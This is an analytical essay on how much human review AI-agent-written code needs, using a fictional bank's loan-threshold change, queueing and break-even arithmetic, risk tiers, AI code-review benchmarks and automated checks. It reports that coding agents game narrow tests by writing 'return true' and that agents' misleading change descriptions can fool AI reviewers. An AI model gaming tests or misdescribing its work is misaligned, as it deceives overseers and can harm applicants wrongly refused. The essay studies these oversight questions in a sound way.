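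*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that, in code from 224 organisations that work on AI, human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. AI-written changes were reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor. Review rates were lowest for people the paper calls fleet operators, presumably engineers who run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed about half of these operators' changes in early 2024 and later under 30%, or about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

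If a bank requires human review of every change without adding reviewers, some changes will therefore probably go unread, and which ones will depend on the reviewers' workload. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go without human review. Even a bank that prefers to review everything should have such a list ready for when its reviewers can't keep up.

### Where the figures on review costs come from

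Kang relies on two papers from Atlassian for his claim that human feedback is expensive, but they support it less well than he suggests. *Human-in-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri et al., 2024) describes a tool that drafts a plan and then code for a task, and lets an engineer correct both. Engineers who used it thought it reduced their effort on straightforward tasks, though code quality was sometimes a problem. They approved about four in five of its plans, but fewer than one task in ten ended in merged code. A lot of the reviewing was therefore spent on work that Atlassian never used, though better agents would reduce this waste. The follow-up by Pasuksmit and colleagues (2025) does describe high costs, but mainly the computing cost of running tests to evaluate the agents' code.

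Kang's other main source is Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). From it he takes productivity gains of 20% to 56% on well-defined tasks, a 19% slowdown for experienced developers and review times that are 91% longer. The first two figures describe particular experiments:

- The top of the range, 56%, matches an early experiment in which programmers wrote a small web server with GitHub Copilot.
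- The 19% slowdown comes from a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with 16 experienced open-source developers in early 2025. They used tools that are now well out of date.

The 91% matches a figure Faros AI published in 2025 from the activity records of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their reviews took 91% longer. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, and teams that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways. The figure isn't comparable with the 20% He and colleagues found, because they compared AI-written changes with other changes in the same company and month, and a crowded queue delays both.

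According to Kang, Farrag proposes governing all AI-assisted work through written specifications, whatever its risk. That would make universal review faster, because a reviewer who has "620 or more" in writing can check the loan rule in a minute.

### A reviewer's queue

A simple queue shows why a moderate increase in changes can cause a large increase in delay. Suppose a reviewer can handle 8 changes a day, at about an hour each. The average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

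*average time in days = 1 / (reviews she can do per day − changes arriving per day)*

| Changes arriving per day | Share of her day needed | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | a quarter of a day |
| 7.6 | 95% | two and a half days |
| 8.36 | 104.5% | no limit, because the backlog keeps growing |

The last row is 4 multiplied by the 2.09 from the company's developers. At that rate, her backlog grows by 0.36 changes a day. The growth is easy to overlook in the first month, when it adds about 8 changes, but after 250 working days it reaches 90, or more than eleven days' work. If the load per reviewer exactly doubles, as it roughly did at that company, 8 changes arrive each day, which is as many as she can review. Her backlog still never settles at a stable average, because busy hours add to it and she can't make up the time she loses when there is nothing to review.

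The formula assumes that changes arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around an average of one hour, and that she reviews changes in the order they arrive. It also assumes that she works at the same pace however long the queue is, never reviews a corrected version, and does nothing but review. The last assumption is generous, since most reviewers are engineers with their own work. If she could spend only half of each day on review, her capacity would be 4 changes a day, and she would have been overloaded before the agents arrived.

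Some of the other assumptions make the delay look too long. If every review took exactly an hour, the average delay at 7.6 arrivals a day would be about 1.3 days instead of 2.5. At 8.36 arrivals a day, the backlog would still grow without limit.

Extra staff can solve the problem, and a bank may not need many. Ten full-time reviewers with 8.36 changes each would receive 83.6 a day and complete at most 80. An eleventh would raise the limit to 88. If all eleven took work from one shared queue, the average time per change, including the wait, would be about a third of a day. Universal review is therefore still possible, but the bank has to hire before its reviewers look fully occupied, and it benefits greatly if they can cover for one another. Credit code limits this sharing, because only some of the eleven will know the lending policy.

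The bank can also send fewer changes to human review. At the company in the study, 32% of changes skipped it. If the same share did at the bank, arrivals would drop from 8.36 to about 5.7 a day, and the average time would fall to under half a day. The calculation doesn't depend on which changes skip review.

### When a review pays for itself

Choosing which changes to review requires comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. A review is worth its cost when:

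*fault probability × detection probability × loss > review cost*

The fault probability is the chance that a change still contains a harmful fault after the automated checks, since the bank would catch the other faults without a reviewer. The detection probability is the share of the remaining harmful faults that the reviewer would find.

Suppose a review costs $150 and a fault costs $5,000, roughly what the bank would lose if a broken pipeline held up a dozen engineers for an afternoon. If reviewers catch every fault, reviewing every change saves money when more than 3% of changes are faulty, because 0.03 × $5,000 is $150. If they catch half, the threshold is 6%.

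For credit code the loss is much larger. The earlier fault wrongly refused 600 applicants. Finding them, reassessing their applications and compensating them might cost $500 per person, or $300,000 in total.

| Loss from one fault | Threshold if reviewers catch all faults | If they catch half | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| $300,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

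Reviewers who miss two faults in three are still worth employing if one credit change in 600 would cause such a loss. A more careful review that costs four times as much would be worth its price if one change in 150 would. These results depend much more on the size of the loss than on the exact detection rate, so a bank doesn't have to know exactly how good its reviewers are before it assigns them to the loan service. For software that could lose $460 million, as Knight Capital's did, a $150 review is worth its price if it has a one in three million chance of preventing the loss.

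The loss should include what the applicants suffer as well as what the bank pays them. A bank that counted only its own costs would underestimate the loss from a fault that nobody complained about.

Delay adds to the cost of review. If a change is worth $100 a day to the bank and waits two and a half days for approval, a $150 review costs $400 in total. The thresholds for a $5,000 loss then rise to 8% with perfect reviewers and 16% with reviewers who catch half the errors. Shared knowledge offsets part of the cost. If having a second person understand the pipeline is worth $60 per change, a $150 review with no delay has to prevent only $90 of expected losses, and the thresholds fall to 1.8% and 3.6%.

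The same formula can estimate the value of avoiding classification errors, which is the strongest argument for universal review. Suppose the lowest tier has 1,000 changes in a month, and 20 are mislabelled, since they can affect credit. Suppose also that 2% of all changes contain a harmful fault, reviewers catch a third of those faults, and a fault costs $300,000 in a mislabelled change and $5,000 in any other. Reviewing all 1,000 changes would cost $150,000 a month and prevent about $73,000 of losses. With the other figures unchanged, universal review would pay for itself only if the fault rate were above about 4%.

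More than half of the benefit, $40,000, comes from the 20 mislabelled changes. The bank could review those for $3,000 if it knew which they were, so improving the labels is worth some money. The calculation also assumes that the extra work doesn't make reviewers less careful elsewhere. If their detection rate fell from a third to a quarter on 50 credit changes a month, the bank would lose another $25,000.

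All of these inputs are invented, and the fault rate is the one a bank is least likely to know. It could estimate the rate by having someone closely examine a random sample of its merged changes. A bank that finds 60 harmful faults in 1,000 internal changes has a good case for reviewing them all, while one that finds 5 should spend the money elsewhere.

### How much speed the tiers keep

Kang estimates that his three tiers would keep about 91% of the speed of agents that nobody oversees. His central assumptions are:

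| Tier | Share of tasks | Speed kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 20% | 85% |
| 3 | 70% | 98% |

He multiplies each share by its speed and adds the results. This gives the right average if the shares measure working time. But he calls them shares of volume, which suggests that they count tasks. If the tasks are of equal size, the bank should instead add up the time each one takes.

Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour without oversight. With oversight, the seven in Tier 3 take 7.14 hours in total, the two in Tier 2 take 2.35 and the one in Tier 1 takes 1.82. The total is 11.31 hours instead of 10, so the bank keeps 88% of the speed. Kang's pessimistic and optimistic assumptions give 84% and 97%, which the same correction changes to 78% and 96%.

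This is a small error, and 88% would still be a good result. His example timings for the three tiers, about four hours, 45 minutes and 8 minutes, are a bigger problem. If the four-hour task ran at 55% of its normal speed, it would have taken 2 hours 12 minutes without oversight. That is a long time for an agent to spend lowering a loan threshold, compared with the 8 minutes another agent takes to add retry logic.

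Even if the speeds and timings are correct, the tasks differ in length. With the shares in the table, the average task takes about 39 minutes with oversight and 26 without, so the bank keeps only 68% of its speed. If all three tasks would have taken about 8 minutes without oversight, the bank keeps about 20%. Kang could fairly reply that elapsed time includes waiting, and an agent can work on something else while a person decides. The estimate then depends on how much other work is available, which he doesn't discuss.

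Kang contrasts his 91% with 45% to 65% under uniform oversight. That range matches the speeds he assumes for Tier 1, so he is comparing against a bank where a person approves the plan and the deployment for every task, including retry logic. Few people who favour universal review want that much. He also calls his estimate broadly consistent with about 81% under Farrag's uniform governance. He doesn't explain the 81%, but it equals 100% minus the 19% slowdown in METR's trial. If it came from there, it measures how experienced developers worked with early-2025 tools and has little to do with governance.

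A fairer comparison would keep Kang's Tier 1 for strategic functions and have a person approve the deployment of everything else, as in his Tier 2. With his assumed speeds and tasks of equal length, that policy keeps about 81% of the speed, against 88% with all three tiers. By his figures, deploying internal changes without approval gains the bank about eight percentage points of speed. The gain would be larger if engineers had to wait for each approval. For example, if waiting lengthened every Tier 3 task from 8 minutes to 45, the average task would take about 65 minutes instead of 39.

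## When automated checks may replace the human approver

Risk tiers determine which changes a person must approve. Some software firms argue that people shouldn't read agent-written code at all, and should instead write specifications and tests and monitor the software once it is live.

### The case against reading code

A reviewer who spends an hour reading the 620 change protects the bank only from a fault in that change. If she spends the same hour writing down what should happen to applicants who score 619, 620, 639 and 640, the bank can check those cases automatically on every later change to the loan service. At 50 credit changes a month, those checks would run 600 times a year.

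Human reading also can't keep pace as agents write more, while running another thousand tests mostly costs computing time. And banks already depend on purchased software whose code none of their staff have read. They judge it by how it behaves, so they could treat an agent's code in the same way. (Somebody at the vendor has presumably read the purchased code, though.)

Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends development in which nobody writes or reviews code, provided the firm knows what it wants and how it will prove that it got it. Mechanical Orchard modernises old systems, where this condition is easier to meet than usual because the old system's behaviour can serve as the specification.

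### StrongDM's software factory

The best-known holder of this view is StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can log in to a company's systems. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rules, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People at StrongDM still define what a system should do, the scenarios it must handle and the constraints that matter.

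McCarthy's team found early on that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing "return true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. The team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. It runs them thousands of times an hour against working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, then uses an AI model to help judge what share of the runs would satisfy the user.

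Simon Willison, a programmer from outside the company, saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the imitation services and the simulated users in October 2025, and describes them in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026). StrongDM has also published about 32,000 lines of code for one of its tools, which other people can inspect. But neither McCarthy nor Willison gives a fault rate, a satisfaction score or a comparison with reviewed code. The factory evidently produces software that runs, but it is unknown whether it produces fewer faults than a team that reads its code.

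The factory is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models. The fictional bank would pay about $1,200 a day for a full-time reviewer (eight reviews at $150 each), so the factory may replace the cost of one reviewer with a similar computing bill.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that AI models judge the work of AI models, and that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. A more basic problem for credit code is that a faulty rule can earn a score that looks excellent. If 8 of the bank's 2,000 daily applicants score exactly 620, the faulty rule still gives the right answer to at least 99.6% of applicants.

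Delinea, an identity-security company, has since bought StrongDM. In March 2026 Delinea announced a product with Yubico, a maker of hardware security keys, that lets a firm require a person to authorise a production deployment by signing with a physical key (Yubico, 2026). The announcement mentions software factories, which suggests that Delinea expects customers to want a human approver somewhere. This is consistent with McCarthy's rule, since the person approves the deployment and need not read the code.

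### Five checks on the loan threshold

The fictional bank could run five kinds of automated check on the change from 640 to 620:

| Check | What it compares | Does it catch the 620 fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code with worked examples | Yes, if someone other than the agent supplied an example at 620 |
| Formal proof | The code with a written rule, for every possible applicant | Yes, if the rule includes 620 |
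| Replay of past applications | The new version's decisions with the old version's | Yes, if the bank has worked out whose decision should change |
| Fairness test | Approval rates between groups | Almost certainly not |
| Review by a second AI model | The code with the request or the agent's description | Probably, if it sees the original request |

Tests are only as reliable as their expected answers, so the useful ones are those that a loan officer writes and the agent can't read or edit. Even these tests cover only the cases the loan officer thought of.

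**Formal proof** removes that limit. A proving tool analyzes the code's logic and either shows that the code obeys a stated rule for all inputs or finds an input that breaks the rule. Given the rule "approve an applicant who passes every other check if and only if her score is 620 or more", it would return the applicant at 620 as a counterexample. The bank doesn't need a proof for a single threshold, because American credit scores usually run from 300 to 850 and a test can try all 551 of them. But a rule that combines the score with 1,000 income bands and 120 possible values for months since a missed payment has about 66 million cases, so a proof may be more practical.

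A proof doesn't cover the parts of the system outside the rule. If the nightly feed turns missing scores into zeros, the proven code will apply the rule correctly but refuse people because of false data.

**Replay** is parallel running on stored applications, so the bank gets a month of comparisons in minutes. Of last month's 60,000 applications, about 240 would have a score of exactly 620, and the faulty version changes none of their decisions. Replay is also good at finding changes nobody asked for. If the agent also altered the interest calculation, replay would show different rates for thousands of applicants, provided the bank compares rates and letters as well as approvals. But people who knew the minimum was 640 may not have applied, so the stored applications may contain too few of the people the change affects.

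**Fairness tests** miss the 620 fault because refusing eight people a day barely changes any group's approval rate. They are meant for cases like the affordability rule that ignores second jobs. The code for that rule passes its tests, the proof succeeds, and the replay shows exactly the changes the request implies, so only the comparison between groups gives anyone a reason to question the request itself.

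### What AI reviewers find

AI reviewers improved a great deal in 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI models on 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. The models were not told that a bug was there. The best model available in February listed the bug among its top five findings 47.7% of the time. By July, the best model did so 71.9% of the time, at about $3 and ten minutes per review.

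A model review costs about $3 per change, so a bank should probably have a model review every change. Even if it caught only a third of the faults in the bank's own code, the review would pay for itself if about one change in 550 would otherwise cause a $5,000 loss. This estimate excludes the time engineers spend on false alarms.

Yang and colleagues built their sample half from bugs that reviewers caught before the merge and half from bugs that surfaced afterwards. They write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs and that humans and the best model together would catch 82.1%, but the 50% follows from that split and isn't a human detection rate. The results for each half are more useful. The best model found 64.2% of the bugs that the original review had missed, which is a strong reason to add it. It also missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught, so a firm that dropped its human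 reviewers would miss some bugs they would have caught.

Credit code is likely to be harder for models to review than the open-source sample. On another 800 changes from two large company codebases, the models' performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider system or a test run. The models also sometimes accepted misleading descriptions of a change. If the coding agent describes its change as "require a score above 620", a reviewing model that relies on the description will find that the code matches it, even if that is the wrong rule.

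These figures don't show that an AI reviewer could approve changes by itself. Every change in the sample contained a bug, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models object to sound code. The best model listed about six findings per change. If the bank blocked every change with a finding, it might release almost nothing, so somebody has to decide which findings matter. Pereira and colleagues tested somewhat older models, which found about a third of known defects. They conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and shouldn't decide what merges. They also warn against judging a tool by how sensible its comments seem. One commercial tool's comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

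### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A bank might hope to make up for the misses by adding a second AI reviewer. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss the same faults:

*chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed*

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both. If the second reviewer misses 80% of the faults the first one missed, adding that reviewer only reduces the share of missed faults from 30% to 24%.

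Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. In code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 samples and found that they largely detected the same bugs. In 19 samples none of them found anything, and pooling two models' findings lowered the overall score because it mainly added false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is a little more encouraging, since two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. However, these figures don't measure how often the models missed the same bugs.

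The same problem arises when a model reviews code written by a closely related model, which is the usual arrangement. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified about 249,000 agent-written pull requests that received an AI review. In 84% of them, a reviewer was the product that wrote the code.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may matter more than choosing a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that voted after reading the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals. Checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. For the 620 change, the bank should show the reviewing model the product manager's original request and withhold the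 coding agent's summary of it.

Automated checks don't help if the request is wrong. If the product manager types "above 620" when the lending committee agreed on "620 or more", the code can pass the tests, the proof and every model review and still wrongly refuse applicants who score exactly 620. A human code reviewer would probably miss the error too, unless she had seen the committee's decision.

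Requests are also often incomplete. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gave 11 models tasks from 35 open-source projects. On average, the models resolved 60.7% of the stated tasks but anticipated only 14.8% of the defects that the task description didn't mention. Maintainers found those defects eventually, so people had presumably missed them at first too. A request to lower the minimum score doesn't mention applicants who have no score, and a checker given only that request is unlikely to test how the code handles them.

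### Approving the rule instead of the code

A middle position keeps the human approver but changes what she approves. For the 620 change it could work like this:

1. The product manager and a lending officer write the rule in a form that a machine can evaluate, with worked examples, including an applicant at exactly 620 and one with no score.
2. The bank stores the rule and the examples where the coding agent can't edit them.
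3. The agent writes the code, and separate tools test it, compare it with the rule and replay last month's applications.
4. The lending officer sees which decisions changed, by score, along with any change in interest rates or refusal letters, and approves or rejects the release.

If the agent makes its usual mistake, step 3 should catch it. If the examples are incomplete, she can still catch the mistake at step 4, where the report shows that more than half of the applicants at 621 went from refusal to approval and none of those at 620 did. That difference is much easier to see in a list than a missing equals sign is in a diff. She also knows lending, which the engineer who reads the diff may not.

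Translating the requirement into a formal rule is the first step, and the hard one. Kainan and Hershman note that an automatic policy check can't settle whether code matches a requirement written in prose. A minimum score is easy to translate, but "treat irregular income sensibly" isn't. If an agent does the translating, a person has to check the translation as carefully as she would have checked the code.

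This approach has other weaknesses. The lending officer can approve a reassuring report without checking it, just as an engineer can with a diff, so the bank should plant faults here too. The replay won't reveal whether the new code also writes applicants' incomes to an unprotected log. Stanford Law School worries that when unread software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. If the bank's engineers stopped reading the loan service's code entirely, the bank would find out during an outage how much they had forgotten about it.

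Still, for a change that a precise rule can describe completely, this protects better than a ninety-second look at the code, and it keeps a named person answerable for the rule. It also fits Kang's Tier 1, which has no separate step for reading code. If nobody can write such a rule, or if the change affects permissions or personal data, an engineer should also read the code. The bank can let automated checks replace the approver altogether only when a fault would do little damage, would be noticed quickly and could not affect a credit decision.

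### Kang's rollout order

Kang recommends introducing his framework in six phases:

1. Set up evidence capture and monitoring before agents get permission to deploy.
2. Run the classification in shadow mode and compare it with human judgment.
3. Enforce Tier 3, for internal tooling.
4. Enforce Tier 2, for customer-facing code.
5. Enforce Tier 1, for strategic functions.
6. Reclassify work based on the evidence collected.

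Starting where mistakes do the least harm is sensible, but Kang doesn't specify which rules apply to strategic code during the first four phases. The order is safe if agents get access to each kind of code only when its tier takes effect, because no agent would then touch the loan service until phase 5. But engineers at a bank that has adopted agents are probably already using them on the loan service, in which case the most dangerous code gets its new controls last. Withholding deployment permission from agents doesn't solve this, since an engineer can merge and deploy what an agent wrote.

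The bank therefore has to use access permissions, not a memo, to bar agents from credit code until phase 5. The ban has to cover the date library, the nightly feed, shared settings and the pipeline that releases the loan service. Several of these count as internal tooling, which Kang's order opens to agents first.

If the bank can't enforce a ban, it should instead require human approval for strategic code from the first day. Kang's central estimate is that such code accounts for only 10% of tasks. The bank can then relax the approval requirement for internal tooling as evidence accumulates. Phased deployment and human oversight can coexist from the start. DBS, a Singapore bank, uses both for its in-house coding assistant CodeBuddy, according to The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*.

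Before the bank reaches phase 5, a good record on internal tools shows that the logs work, that agents stay within their permissions and that engineers can roll back changes. It is much weaker evidence that an agent will interpret a lending rule correctly. A mistake in the build pipeline tends to break the build, so engineers notice it, whereas a wrongly refused loan application looks like any other refusal. An agent that makes the same number of mistakes in both places could therefore have a poor record in the pipeline and a spotless one in the loan service.

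### Twenty clean deployments

In phase 6, Kang allows work to move to a lighter tier if it has at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance staff who oversee the engineers. An anomaly, a security incident, a regulatory change, a wider scope or a new strategic dependency immediately moves the work back to a stricter tier.

Twenty successes are weak evidence. An agent that fails on one change in 20 still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 without a failure. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, the bank solves for *p*:

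*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Here *n* is the number of clean deployments and *p* is the failure rate at which a record that good would occur only one time in 20.

| Clean deployments in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

The second and fourth rows match the earlier break-even points of 9% for internal changes and 0.15% for credit changes, which assume reviewers catch a third of faults. Kang's minimum of 20 is therefore roughly right for internal tooling but about a hundred times too small for credit code.

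The formula assumes that every deployment has the same chance of failing and that one result doesn't affect another. Agents' changes often break the second assumption. If the 20 deployments are four batches of five nearly identical edits, the bank has closer to four independent results, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 53%.

It also assumes the bank would have noticed a failure. Kang's conditions don't include a waiting period, and 20 Tier 1 tasks at four hours each take only 80 hours of work, whereas Wells Fargo's fault ran for years. A credit deployment should count as clean only after someone has checked a sample of its refusals against the lending policy.

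A clean deployment record in Tier 1 is the joint result of the agent and the reviewer, and moving to a lighter tier removes part of the reviewer's contribution. The limit on the rejection rate is meant to account for this, but 5% is loose. If reviewers catch a third of the faulty changes and reject no others, a 4% rejection rate means that about 12% of the agent's changes are faulty.

A new model version should reset the count, even if it performs better on average, because the old deployments came from a different system. Kang doesn't list a new model among his triggers for moving work back up. When Yang and colleagues compared AI reviewers, some upgrades that found more bugs overall also lost up to 8.9% that the earlier model had caught, and an agent that writes code could change just as unevenly. The session records that Kainan and Hershman propose include the model and the version of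 the software that runs it, so a bank that keeps them can count each version separately.

At 50 credit changes a month, the bank would need 40 months to reach 2,000 clean deployments. The two models at either end of Yang and colleagues' comparison were released about five months apart. In that time the bank would collect 250 results, enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 1.2%. It would then have to start again with a new model, so credit code would never qualify on deployments alone.

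The bank could gather evidence faster by giving each new version of the agent a few hundred past requests in a test environment, with the later history of the code removed so that the agent can't look up the answers. The bank already knows how those changes should behave, so it can score the results in days. If the new version gets all 300 right, and the requests are varied enough to count as independent, its failure rate on similar work is probably below 1%. That would justify a lighter tier for much of the bank's software, but 1% is still more than six times the 0.15% that would justify dropping the reviewer from credit code.
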